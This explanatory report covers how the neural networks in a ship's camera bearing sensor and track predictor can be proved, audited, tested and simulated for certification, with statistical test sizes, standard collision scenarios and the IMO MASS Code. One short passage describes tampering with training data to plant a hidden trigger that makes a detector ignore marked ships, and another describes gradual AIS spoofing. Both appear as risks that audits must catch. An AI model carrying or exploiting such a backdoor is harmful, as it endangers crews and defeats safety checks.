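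Proofs can also cover camera movement, but so far only tiny amounts of it. In one competition benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties about images from a moving camera, with rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. The bearing sensor has to work with a roll of 5 degrees, about 20,000 times as much.

When no simple formula describes a change to an image, developers can train another network to generate the changed images. One benchmark generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance and checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The winner proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A network that generates pictures of ships in fog could be used the same way, but the proof would cover only the pictures it can produce, so someone would still have to compare them with photographs of real fog.

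### Proving the system safe if the network meets a contract

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids having to define a ship in pixels. Engineers write a contract for the network, then prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever the network meets it. The argument has two parts:

- The network meets contract C.
- If the network meets C, the whole system is safe.

Suppose the bearing sensor's contract requires it to report every cargo ship before it comes within one nautical mile. At a closing speed of 20 knots, that leaves three minutes before a collision. If the alarm software needs at most 10 seconds and the crew and ship need at most two minutes to get clear, 50 seconds remain. Engineers can prove the alarm software's 10-second limit with conventional methods, without examining the network's weights.

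The first part still needs evidence, which for a large camera network will mostly come from tests. The contract makes these tests more useful because it specifies which ships matter and how early the sensor must find them, while the data sheet requires only that the sensor find 95% of all ships.

A contract can also allow for some mistakes. Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, replaces the camera network with a small probability model for each environmental condition, based on the network's results on recorded data. The method then calculates a limit on the whole system's probability of error that holds however the conditions change. The examples are an aircraft following a taxiway and a simulated small car. The bearing sensor could have one model for ordinary daylight and another for low sun.

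The reliability of such a limit depends on the recorded data and the assumptions about repeated mistakes. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a sensor that misses a ship once may well miss it in all 15 frames of one second. If the sensor missed a ship in 5% of frames, treating each miss as independent would put the chance of this at about 3 in 10²⁰, which could be far too low. The probability model would therefore need data on how long runs of misses last.

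## Testing a network by its inputs and outputs

Mathematical proofs can't yet cover a full-sized ship detector, so most evidence about the bearing sensor has to come from tests. Behavioural tests compare a network's outputs with the right answers. They work for any architecture, but their conclusions depend heavily on how the tester chooses the inputs.

### The VerifAI audit

Koch and colleagues designed the VerifAI audit to establish whether a component works. They leave the question of how it works to the manufacturers, who need the answer to improve their products. The authority therefore does not have to write a new procedure for every architecture, and manufacturers can keep their designs secret.

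The audit has ten steps. If a product fails one, the manufacturer has to rework it.

| Stage | What the auditor does | Bearing sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary audit | Confirms that the product uses AI | Ship recognition probably uses a trained model |
| | Checks how the manufacturer has split it into components | Ship recognition and bearing calculation |
| | Checks the operational design domain (ODD) of each component | Daylight, clear visibility, limited roll and pitch |
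| | Checks the metrics and success criteria | Finds 95% of ships, wrongly flags under 5% of non-ships |
| Main audit | Checks compliance with existing rules | Format of the data stream, symbols on the display |
| | Obtains test data | Images that the manufacturer has not used |
| | Tests inside and outside the ODD | Compares outputs with the criteria |
| | Sets conditions for a re-audit | For example, a new camera |
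| Re-audit | Decides whether one is necessary | |
| | Decides how much to repeat | One component, several or all |

A split into components is acceptable if each set of inputs to a component has an unambiguous output. The auditor can then test ship recognition on images and check the calculated bearings against AIS or radar, although these references can also be wrong. For example, if a 200-metre ship lies broadside one nautical mile away and its AIS antenna is 90 metres from its middle, a perfect bearing to the middle will differ from the bearing to the antenna by 2.8°. The fictitious data sheet doesn't specify how accurate bearings must be, so the auditor would have to assume a sensible value.

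The component should be inactive outside its ODD. This would be hard for the bearing sensor because its only input is the camera's video, so it would have to recognise fog from the picture and estimate the ship's roll from the horizon. It would also need a way to report that it has switched itself off, because otherwise a screen with no marked ships could mean either that the sea is empty or that the sensor is inactive.

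The manufacturer helps the auditor find suitable test data by describing the types of ship in its own data and how often each appears, the number of images without a ship, and the weather and light conditions. The auditor checks that this description uses the same variables as the ODD, obtains new data to match and shows the manufacturer a sample. The manufacturer can then point out differences from what it expected. This can reveal misunderstandings early, but a manufacturer could also object to images only because they are difficult. The auditor should settle such objections by referring to the ODD and keep the sample out of the final test.

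Koch and colleagues suggest storing test data for later audits of similar products. This makes results easier to compare, but every failed audit gives the manufacturer some information about the test. A manufacturer that keeps adjusting its network and retrying on the same images may eventually pass even if the network is no better on new images. A re-audit should therefore include new data.

A re-audit can follow a fixed period, a software update or a change of hardware. If the manufacturer extends the sensor to recognise buoys, it has to replace the frozen model and show that the new one still recognises ships as well as before. In their journal summary, Koch and colleagues add that the auditor can limit a re-audit to the components that have changed. This is safe only if the unchanged components don't depend on the changed ones. A new detector that draws its boxes slightly differently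 will change the bearings, even though the bearing calculation is the same.

### How much the sample table proves

Koch and colleagues illustrate the comparison with invented results for ship recognition:

| | Sensor reports a ship | Sensor reports no ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ship nearby | 980 | 4 |
| No ship nearby | 1 | 265 |

The sensor missed 4 of 984 ships, or 0.41%, and gave 1 false alarm in 266 cases without a ship, or 0.38%. Both rates are far below 5%, but they come from a sample, so the true rates could be higher. A standard upper limit for the miss rate is the value of p that solves this equation:

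Σ C(984, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁸⁴⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to 4

C(984, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 984. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing four misses or fewer if the true miss rate is p. The solution is about 0.93%, so if the images are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below that. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.8% for the false alarm rate.

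The pass mark should account for this uncertainty. If the sensor only has to find 95% of the ships in the test, it can miss 49 of the 984 and still pass. An auditor who wants to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5% can accept no more than 37 misses.

These figures are all valid only if the images are independent, but 984 consecutive frames at 15 frames a second are only 66 seconds of video. They might all show the same ship in the same light, so the later frames would add very little evidence. If the images instead came from ten encounters with different ships, and all four misses came from one encounter, it would be better to count encounters than images. One encounter in ten would then have a miss, and the upper limit on the true share of encounters with a miss would be 39%.

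The rates are also hard for a crew to interpret until someone converts them into numbers of events. With no ships in view, a sensor with a false alarm rate of 0.38% would wrongly report a ship in about 200 of its 54,000 frames an hour. At the permitted rate of 5%, it would do so in 2,700 frames.

Rare failures need much larger tests. If a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p comes from:

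(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

Showing that a network's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,000. A ship that met six other vessels an hour, each in a new situation, would need 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous sailing, to collect 30,000 encounters.

An auditor needs only 59 images without a miss to show a miss rate below 5%, so it could be practical to test each condition separately. The 180 combinations of angle, distance and light in the earlier example would take 10,620 images. However, a good sensor that misses 1% of ships would have a 45% chance of at least one miss in any set of 59. A fair test would use more images for each combination and allow a few misses.

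An auditor of the track predictor has to be even more careful when counting test cases, because one ship that reports every ten seconds for ten hours provides 3,541 overlapping sequences of 60 reports, all from the same voyage.

### Peleska's statistical method

For their freight-train cameras, Peleska and colleagues first calculated how many images a pure input-output test would need. If the network misses a share p of n obstacle images, the margin to add to p for safety is:

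1/(2n) + z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The value of z depends on the required confidence and is 3.09 for 99.9%. For a miss rate of about 4% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the test needs 367,702 images.

They don't consider even this test convincing, because the tester can't show that the images are independent. People choose pictures that look different to them, but the network may process those pictures in much the same way.

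Their alternative uses the weights to sort images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. Some classes contain correct answers, some contain false alarms, and others contain missed obstacles. The test then works as follows:

1. The tester finds the classes in the training and validation images.
2. The tester draws random test images in batches, each large enough to include every known class at least once.
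3. If an image belongs to a new class, the tester adds that class and extends the test.
4. The tester calculates the miss rate in each batch, then uses the average and the spread between batches to set an upper limit.

The researchers worked through an example with invented figures. Ten types of obstacle, alone or in pairs, give 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacle and three of false alarm, which makes 330 rare classes to cover. Covering them all takes 52,617 images on average, and 90,000 were always enough in the researchers' simulations. Five batches of 90,000 images gave an average miss rate of 2%, with an upper limit of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence.

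This total of 450,000 images is similar to that of the pure input-output test, but this test also provides evidence about the inside of the network. So far, the researchers have only tried to find the classes on handwritten digits, with images of random noise representing an empty track. The network made 52 critical errors on 10,000 test images. The tester also still has to draw the images from many different situations, because consecutive video frames aren't independent even when the classes are known.

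An auditor could use the batch calculation without knowing anything about the network. Each batch would come from a different voyage, so the spread between batches would include changes in water, weather and traffic. If the miss rates on five voyages were 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 4%, the average would be 2%, with an upper limit of 3.2% at 95% confidence and 5.9% at 99.9%. These limits would not depend on the number of frames in each voyage. For the track predictor, the auditor would first have to define a miss, for example as a predicted position more than 500 metres from the true one.

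### Graded fog, blur and noise

In a graded test, the tester degrades the same image in steps and records the step at which the network fails. Artificial fog avoids the labelling problem of real fog photographs because the tester starts with a clear picture and knows it contains a ship.

In even fog, the share of light t that reaches the camera directly from an object at distance d is:

t = 0.05^(d/V)

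V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If V is two nautical miles, t is 0.47 for a ship half a mile away and 0.22 for a ship one mile away. The edge filter from the earlier example turns off when t falls below 0.22, so it would not respond to hulls farther away than about half the visibility. A real network has many filters, and some may respond to weaker edges. The auditor could repeat the test at several values of V to find the visibility below which the sensor misses its 95% target. The data sheet could then give that number instead of "clear visibility".

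Blur also weakens edges. Averaging five neighbouring pixels in each row reduces the edge filter's output from 350 to 80, and averaging nine reduces it to zero and turns the neuron off. A distant ship may be only four pixels long in the resized frame, so a blur that hardly affects a nearby ship can erase it. The auditor should therefore report results separately for each distance.

A test with random noise must be repeated many times, because the noise changes the picture differently each time. *SAVER* (2024) describes a toolbox for this kind of sampling. One example adds noise to a handwritten 7 and checks how reliably a convolutional network still reads it correctly. In another, a network must use a noisy camera image to keep a taxiing aircraft near the runway's centreline with 99% probability. Using the formula above, a tester could show this with 299 noisy copies of one scene and no failures,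 but only for that scene and that kind of noise. *BaB-prob* (2025) similarly requires the network to keep the right answer with at least 95% probability, but its method also uses the network's weights.

AIS reports can also get worse in steps. The levels here are only illustrative:

| Fault | Levels to test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reports | 1, 3, 6, 12 and 30 in a row | Increase in prediction error |
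| Delayed reports | 10, 30 and 60 seconds | Increase in prediction error |
| Random position errors | 5, 10, 20 and 50 metres | Spread of the predictions |
| One false position | 100 metres, 500 metres and 2 kilometres | Size and duration of the effect |

The tester should apply each fault at several points in the sequence, since a gap during a turn matters more than one on a straight course. Delays are dangerous if the program uses the time a report arrived instead of the time the ship measured its position. At 12 knots, a 30-second delay would make the program place the ship 185 metres behind its true position.

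False reports deserve particular attention because manipulation of AIS and false satellite positioning signals are increasing, according to Fraunhofer CML's *Newsletter 4.25* (2025). A jump of two kilometres is easy to reject, but an attacker could shift each report five metres further than the last. Over 60 reports, the error would reach about 300 metres and look like a physically possible sideways drift of one knot. A predictor that continued this drift for another ten minutes would put the ship about 600 metres from its true position. The network can't detect the deception from plausible reports alone, so the test should also check whether another sensor, such as radar, reveals it.

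### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input, so the method works on unlabelled recordings. The bearing sensor should satisfy these relations, among others:

- If the tester mirrors the picture, a ship 30° to the right should appear 30° to the left.
- If the tester darkens the picture slightly, every box should stay where it is.
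- If the tester rotates the picture by 5°, each box should move by an amount that geometry predicts. A ship at the camera's height and 45° to the right moves about 63 pixels up or down in the full-size frame, but its bearing in the picture changes by only 0.1°.

Pei and colleagues' driving network would have failed a relation like the second one, because it steered into the guardrail when a road image was darkened.

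A metamorphic test can't replace labelled data. A sensor that never detects a ship would pass all three relations, because its output would contain no boxes however the image changed. The auditor should therefore start from images where the sensor detected at least one ship, and use labelled images to measure how many ships it misses.

The track predictor needs different relations. Moving a whole track ten kilometres north should move the prediction by the same distance, but only where no coasts or traffic lanes influence the ship. Repeating a report that has already arrived should not change the prediction, and removing one report from a steady, straight course should change it very little. Mirroring a track may not be a fair test. The COLREGs often require a ship to turn to starboard, so a good predictor could reasonably treat port and starboard turns differently.

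### Synthetic images as test data

Koch and colleagues consider generated data promising for audits because the manufacturer can't have used it in development, the auditor can produce almost any amount of it, and it can come with the correct answers. They distinguish augmentation, which alters existing images, for example by adding objects, from synthesis, which creates new ones with a game engine or an image generator. They also suggest storing the instructions for each scene instead of the images, so that an authority can recreate the images when needed.

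Game engines are more suitable than image generators for making test pictures, because a game engine places each ship at a known distance and angle and can therefore calculate the correct box and bearing. Koch and colleagues also show pictures from DALL-E 2, an image generator, for prompts such as "fleet of ships on the horizon during a storm". Generators have improved greatly since 2022, but a picture made from a short prompt still doesn't come with a measured distance or bearing. Somebody would have to draw the boxes by hand, and the picture couldn't be used to test the bearing calculation. The generator may also have been trained on the same public photographs as the ship detector, so its pictures may be less independent than they seem.

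The researchers assume that augmented test data works better than purely real or purely synthetic data. They base this on experiments with training data, which don't show whether the same is true for testing. Variety in training data helps a network learn even if some images look artificial, but a test meant to estimate how often the sensor will fail at sea must use data that resembles the conditions there.

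Studies from 2026 suggest caution in interpreting tests on synthetic images. Pasting ships into real backgrounds could itself influence a network, and Mohammad and Younis had to correct for this when they swapped ship parts. Liang and colleagues' YOLOX-S detector also did much worse on a mixture of three photograph collections than on its own collection. If changing the collection of real photographs can matter that much, a poor result on synthetic images may be due to their style rather than to the ships in them. Good results are also hard to interpret, since artificial scenes may be cleaner and easier than real ones.

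The auditor can measure how differently the sensor performs on real and artificial images by creating artificial versions of several hundred real photographs, with the same types of ship, distances, angles and light. If the sensor misses 4% of the real ships and 12% of the artificial ones, the artificial images can't provide a reliable failure rate. They could still help the auditor search for weaknesses. If the sensor repeatedly misses artificial ships against a low sun, the auditor knows to obtain real photographs in those conditions next. The figures for the certificate should come from real images.

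### What an auditor can miss by looking only at outputs

A network can give the right answer for a bad reason. Peleska and colleagues count such answers as errors, following ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. Their example is a network that recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath it, so it may miss a hat on a table. Similarly, a ship detector might rely on the wake. Each ship it found would count as a success in an output test, which would reveal the problem only if the images included enough ships without wakes.

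Rare triggers are even harder to find. Someone who tampers with the training data can teach a network to ignore any ship with a particular marking but otherwise behave normally. If one image in 100,000 contained the marking, a random test of 984 images would have a 1% chance of including it, and a test of 30,000 would have a 26% chance. Inspecting the weights might not reveal the trigger either. Records of where the training data came from could be more useful, but an auditor who considers only inputs and outputs has no reason to ask for them.

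Several components may also fail together. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the risk for a freight train with six recognition channels, each of which misses 4% of obstacles. An obstacle goes unnoticed only if all six miss it. With two obstacles a day and independent channels, this would happen 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. If all six always missed the same obstacles, it would happen about once every 300 hours, or ten million times as often.

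To check whether two channels are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues propose finding the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer and testing statistically whether the two sets are related. This would detect channels that rely on the same features. However, two channels could use different parts of a ship and both still miss it in poor light. The researchers acknowledge that the railway standard they use accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against imperfect machine learning.

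An auditor can detect some shared errors from outputs alone by running both channels on the same images. If each channel misses 4% of 10,000 ships and their errors are independent, about 16 ships should be missed by both. If both miss the same 200 ships, their errors are clearly related. An auditor who tests each channel on different images could not detect this relationship.

The auditor's need to know something about the design is clearest when a component has memory. VerifAI requires an unambiguous output for each set of inputs. An LSTM meets this requirement only if "inputs" means everything it has processed since its last reset, and an auditor who doesn't know about the memory can't choose the right sequence to test. The same applies to a camera system that combines several frames, which could do well on video but badly on the same frames in random order, or the reverse.

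Input-output tests are still necessary despite these problems. They are the most direct way to measure how often a network fails, and structural coverage has been a poor guide to failures. But the auditor could also require a short declaration, applicable to any architecture, that states whether the component has a memory and when it resets, how much the program shrinks the image, where the training data came from, and whether any backup component shares that data. The manufacturer wouldn't have to reveal the network's weights, and the auditor could use each answer to choose better tests.

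## Testing the whole navigation system in simulated encounters

A ship detector can miss a vessel in hundreds of frames without affecting safety, but losing it for a few seconds when the ship needs to turn can cause a collision. A missed detection affects safety only if it changes how the ship manoeuvres. The ship then ends up in a different place, where its camera records different images from those it would have recorded after a correct detection. Stored test images can't reproduce this effect because they stay the same whatever the network outputs.

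Good test scores for every component don't rule out a failure of the whole system. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* that subsystems that each work correctly can still cause a failure when they interact. Developers therefore also connect the components in a simulator and have the system steer a simulated ship through encounters with other ships.

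### The test loop

For the bearing sensor and the track predictor, a full test would run like this:

1. A test program sets up the scenario. In an example from DNV's *Input files*, a guide to the classification society's traffic generator, the ship under test heads north at 10 knots. Another ship approaches from 2° off the bow at 1.2 times that speed, timed to meet it after 15 minutes. The two start about 5.5 nautical miles apart.
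2. The simulator generates what the sensors would receive, here a camera picture and AIS reports.
3. The camera network draws its boxes, and the LSTM predicts the other ship's track.
4. The planning software decides whether to change course or speed.
5. A model of the ship's dynamics calculates how the hull responds to the rudder and engine. The simulator moves every ship forward by one time step and returns to step 2.
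6. When the encounter ends, a scoring program measures the closest distance between the ships and checks the manoeuvres against the COLREGs.

Distance is easy to score, but compliance with the COLREGs is not, because the rules use terms such as "ample time". Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023) note in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* that such terms have a definite meaning only in a specific situation. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) argues for automatic scoring because there are too many simulations to judge by hand. Deciding whether a vessel is safe to operate also requires a pass mark. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* produces scores that show whether one software version is better than the last, but does not settle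 what that mark should be.

In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this loop to find out how accurate the sensors have to be. They added random errors to the other ship's position and ran each encounter 1,000 times at each error level. The accuracy a planner needs depends on the type of encounter. In a crossing, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres with perfect positions to about 330 metres once the errors had a standard deviation of 8 metres or more. In a head-on encounter, it fell only from 374 to about 365 metres, and not until the standard deviation exceeded 15 metres.

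They also counted course changes of more than 10°, because the COLREGs call for few and obvious manoeuvres. Even with perfect positions, the ship made about seven such changes in the crossing, compared with about three in the head-on encounter. Løvoll and colleagues think this probably reflects a weakness in the planner, which testing the sensors alone could not have revealed.

### A crossing with a 20-second gap

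Suppose a small craft without radar heads north at 12 knots. A ship without AIS is 0.69 nautical miles away, 30° to the right of the bow, and heads west at the same speed. Every ten seconds, the system estimates the ship's position from the camera image and passes the estimate to a version of the LSTM trained on such estimates. On these courses the two vessels would pass 332 metres apart. The planner acts only if the predicted distance is below 300 metres, so the craft holds its course.

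The other ship now turns 30° to port to enter a channel, which puts the two ships on course to collide in two minutes. At the same moment, glare from a low sun stops the camera network from detecting the other ship for 20 seconds. The program fills in the two missing positions by extending the old course. With a long, steady track in its memory, the LSTM keeps predicting that the ship will pass ahead, even after the camera network detects it again.

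Once the LSTM recognises the turn, the planner turns the craft 60° to starboard. The delays in the table are invented. The distances are calculated as if each turn were instantaneous, so real ships would pass closer.

| What happens | The craft turns after | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| The camera keeps the ship in view | 30 seconds | 481 m |
| The camera loses it for 20 seconds, and the LSTM then recovers at its usual speed | 50 seconds | 374 m |
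| The camera loses it for 20 seconds, and the false track delays the LSTM by another 40 | 90 seconds | 160 m |

The gap alone would have been harmless, and most of the danger comes from the LSTM's slow recovery.

All three parts would probably pass component tests. The camera network missed 300 consecutive frames, but that is only 0.6% of an hour's video, and the data sheet allows it to miss 5% of ships. The second invented position was 64 metres from the true one, which would hardly change the LSTM's average error over thousands of tracks. The planner responded correctly to the track it received.

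A system test would reveal the 160-metre pass, but the tester would need a log of the boxes, positions and predicted tracks at each step to find the cause. Component tests are better for the next stage because developers can feed the LSTM the same false positions at different points in a turn and measure how long it takes to recover. A system test could also show that the fault doesn't matter on another vessel, for example because its radar keeps tracking a ship while the camera can't see it.

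### Standard encounters

Researchers used to test navigation algorithms on very few encounters. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020. In 86 of them, researchers simulated between one and 12 scenarios, often designed by hand. In three others, they used a real or model boat, and the remaining 43 reported no verification. Only 48% of the papers described algorithms meant to comply with the COLREGs.

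Since then, DNV has published a standard set of 55 situations, each with one to three other ships. The set covers head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters between power-driven vessels in sight of one another. Pedersen and colleagues chose the situations using historical traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. They intend the set for rapid "pre-screening". Software that fails any situation needs an update before the next round, while software that passes them all moves on to a much larger set from the traffic generator. The generator can vary the speeds, bearings and meeting times without limit, and can reject any situation in which the other ship's path crosses land.

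In 18 months' work for defence organisations in Singapore and the Netherlands, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) built a testbed for running such scenarios in large numbers (*Autonomy testbed for USVs*, 2026). The testbed scores safe navigation, COLREGs compliance and operational performance, such as how efficiently a vessel reaches its waypoints. MARIN used it to compare two collision avoidance systems, but its announcement does not name them or give their scores. MARIN calls the testbed a proof of concept and hopes to develop it for certification bodies.

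MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reported that Robosys Automation had run its navigation software through the 55 DNV scenarios at MARIN. The tests also included dense traffic from AIS records, fishing vessels, navigation near the shore, randomly generated encounters and cases devised by experts. MARIN measured how well the software avoided collisions, complied with the COLREGs and resumed its mission afterwards.

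The article reads like a supplier's announcement. It gives no scores and doesn't say how many scenarios the software passed, how close the ships came or what counted as a failure. The headline uses the word "validates", although according to the text the testbed will be able to validate such systems "once mature". The article mentions no cameras or other sensors, so the campaign shouldn't count as evidence about object recognition.

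The article calls the evaluation independent, but Robosys and MARIN have worked together since 2018. Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reported that MARIN used an earlier version of the software as a reference for comparing other systems, and later as the benchmark while developing its tests. The tests may therefore suit this software's way of navigating better than a competitor's, even if MARIN scored the software fairly. Published scores for several products would help to settle this.

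### Searching for failures

Testing every combination of ten values for each of five quantities in an encounter takes 100,000 simulations. Automated search reduces this number by using earlier results to choose the next case.

Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, begin by writing the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. It has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and it gives each simulation a score as well as a pass or fail. For the requirement that the distance d between two ships must always be at least 300 metres, the score is:

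score = the lowest value of d(t) − 300 at any time t in the encounter

The three crossings in the table above score +181, +74 and −140. A positive score measures how much margin was left, so the search program can use positive scores to track whether it is getting closer to a failure.

The program then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of every untested case and the uncertainty of each estimate. It picks a case with a low expected score or high uncertainty, simulates it and updates the model. Suppose the LSTM recovers at its usual speed, and the program has tested camera gaps of zero and 20 seconds. The score fell from +181 to +74, so the program might test a gap of 40 seconds next. With that gap, the craft would turn after 70 seconds and pass at 267 metres, a failure with a score of −33. The search stops when it finds a failure or has covered the whole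 range of cases to a chosen level of confidence.

Torben and colleagues tried the method on a collision avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. The method finished in a practical amount of time and found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by trying every combination. However, the confidence level depends on the model's assumptions. A Gaussian process normally assumes that similar cases have similar scores, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that minor changes to an encounter can sometimes trigger a failure. A camera network makes this problem worse, since a slightly darker picture can change its output.

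Sitorus and colleagues instead train a program to cause collisions. It controls several other ships and is rewarded for steering them towards an interception and penalized for abrupt turns that no real ship would make. It needs a memory because it can't observe all of the internal state of the system under test. After training on many traffic situations, the program also worked in different encounters, and the researchers could adapt it to work against another version of the collision avoidance software. Manufacturers can supply their software in compiled form, so they don't have to reveal how it works.

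A collision found this way is not always the software's fault, because a determined attacker may leave the ship no way to avoid it. Someone has to check whether any reasonable manoeuvre would have prevented the collision. As with coverage-guided testing, the number of failures found doesn't indicate how often they would happen at sea.

### A contract for a ferry

Many of these tests concern the planner, so developers need a way to connect their results to the networks. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, do this for a passenger ferry that follows a fixed route and avoids collisions by changing speed. Each component has a contract stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others:

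| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Person or system responsible for the ferry | | A valid route and a safe minimum distance |
| Sensing | Obstacles behave as expected at this location | Data on obstacles and on the ferry itself, within an agreed accuracy |
| Motion planner | The route, sensing and positioning guarantees hold | The next command keeps the ferry in a safe state |
| Positioning system | It receives a command | The ferry moves as commanded, within an agreed accuracy |

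The contracts determine what the tester has to simulate. A planner test requires the simulator to produce every kind of sensing error that the contract permits and the scoring program to measure the guaranteed distance. Glomsrud and colleagues leave for further research how to choose enough tests, how to score them and how to show that the simulator is realistic enough. They report the contracts but no simulation results, so the study describes a method and does not show that the ferry is safe.

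The contract assumes that the planner receives data on all obstacles, which no camera network for detecting ships can guarantee. A more realistic contract would limit how long data on an obstacle may be missing. In the crossing above, the craft has to turn within 64 seconds to pass at least 300 metres away. The LSTM normally takes 30 seconds to recognise a turn, which leaves 34 seconds for the gap in camera data and any extra delay while the LSTM recovers. Developers can test whether the two networks together stay within that limit.

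### What the simulator leaves out

Many simulations bypass the camera network. Løvoll and colleagues add random errors to the ships' true positions, and they acknowledge that they did not base these errors on measurements from real sensors. A real network tends to miss a ship in many frames in a row. The team's simulator includes a tracker that can bridge such gaps, but the published tests vary only the position errors. Developers could make these tests more realistic by recording when their detector loses ships at sea and replaying those gaps in the simulator.

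Simulated images allow the test to include the camera network, but like synthetic still images, they may not trigger the faults that real images do. For example, if the simulator draws a wake behind every ship, the test would not reveal that a detector relies on wakes.

Developers can also tune their software to a fixed list of scenarios, just as they can to a stored set of test images. The DNV scenario files are public, so an audit should include new variants, such as the same encounters from slightly different angles.

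Standard encounters leave out some of the conditions in which ships collide. The DNV set doesn't cover the COLREGs rule for restricted visibility. Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, has proposed a test of 80 scenarios that includes restricted visibility and coastal waters. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) presents scenarios based on 19 real collisions in South Korean waters, seven of them in ports. These scenarios include speed changes, strong currents and situations in which the rules could not be applied strictly.

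Nine of the 12 collisions in open water happened at night, when the bearing sensor should be inactive. A test of the whole system would have to include the night hours and check that the ship remains safe without the sensor.

### Trials on the water

Sea trials expose the system to real glare, spray and ship motion, but only for a limited time. Pedersen and colleagues expect trials and early operation to reveal mostly common failures, while some situations may first occur after 10 or 100 years of service. They still consider real trials necessary to validate the simulations. A tester could repeat a trial encounter in the simulator and compare the tracks. If the real ship turned 20 seconds later than the simulated one, the simulator would overstate the safety margins.

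*Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* describes a method in which a physical vessel responds to simulated traffic, so testers can stage a near-collision without endangering a crew. Tests using this method exposed limitations in a collision avoidance function. The hull, engine and weather are real, but an onboard camera can't capture the simulated ships, so a computer still has to supply their images or positions.

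Robosys Automation's *VOYAGER AI High Speed Autonomy Trials In Stiletto Program* reports successful trials at high speed and in complex traffic. The company says the trials are further evidence that the software is mature, but it gives no supporting figures, such as the number of encounters, the closest distances or how often a person had to intervene.

According to DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety*, the partners in the SAFEMATE project developed, tested and deployed a system that warns navigators of uncharted obstacles. The partners were DNV, the ferry company Torghatten Sør, two Kongsberg companies and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The project also funded the study by Løvoll and colleagues. A navigator still decides what to do, so a missed obstacle is less likely to cause an accident than on a ship that steers itself. Such a system could also collect the evidence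 needed for simulations if it recorded each obstacle that the crew saw and the network missed.

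## What classification societies and regulators accept

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the French classification society Bureau Veritas both expect developers to define the conditions in which a ship's neural network should work, choose suitable tests and limits, and justify these choices to whoever approves the ship or product. Neither has set a pass mark. Their demands are almost the same for convolutional networks and LSTMs. Designers can make approval easier by limiting the damage that a network's errors can do, for example by adding a radar or a separate monitor.

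### The MASS Code

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is the first global framework for ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and governments can apply it voluntarily from 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships and applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even when a crew on board handles the rest. More automation does not by itself bring a ship under the Code. A bearing sensor that only marks ships for an officer would probably not be covered unless it also fed software that steers the ship.

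IMO wrote the Code to be technology neutral, and its software chapter mentions neither machine learning nor any type of neural network. Developers can use existing software standards to show that they follow the Code's principles. Its examples include IEC 61508 and Unified Requirement E22, which work well for the bearing calculation but provide little evidence about trained weights.

One of the principles could cause difficulty. Software should be "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", including in every decision-making process. Read strictly, this would rule out a deep network, since nobody can fully explain how two million weights produced a bounding box. But the stated purpose, in the same paragraph, is for the relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding, supported by auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A supplier could provide all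 of these for a trained network. Until IMO clarifies the principle, flag states (the countries that register ships and approve them) may interpret it differently.

Other provisions are easier to turn into tests:

| What IMO expects | Bearing sensor | Track predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD) | Recognises fog and too much roll | Recognises long gaps between reports |
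| Tests include wrong and unexpected inputs, sequences and timing | Glare, a dirty lens, frozen video | Missing, late and false reports |
| The ship can operate safely by other means if the navigation system fails | Radar or a lookout | A constant-velocity prediction |
| Operators can override the navigation system through independent controls | Manual steering | Manual steering |

The second row is especially useful for LSTMs because some of their faults appear only in particular sequences. An auditor could use it to justify testing whole tracks, even without a rule written for LSTMs.

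Approval has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. Before the main tests, the developer submits a verification and validation plan to the flag state. They also agree on criteria for judging the results, and these criteria should ensure the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. For the bearing sensor, someone would first have to find out how often a human lookout misses a cargo ship in the same conditions.

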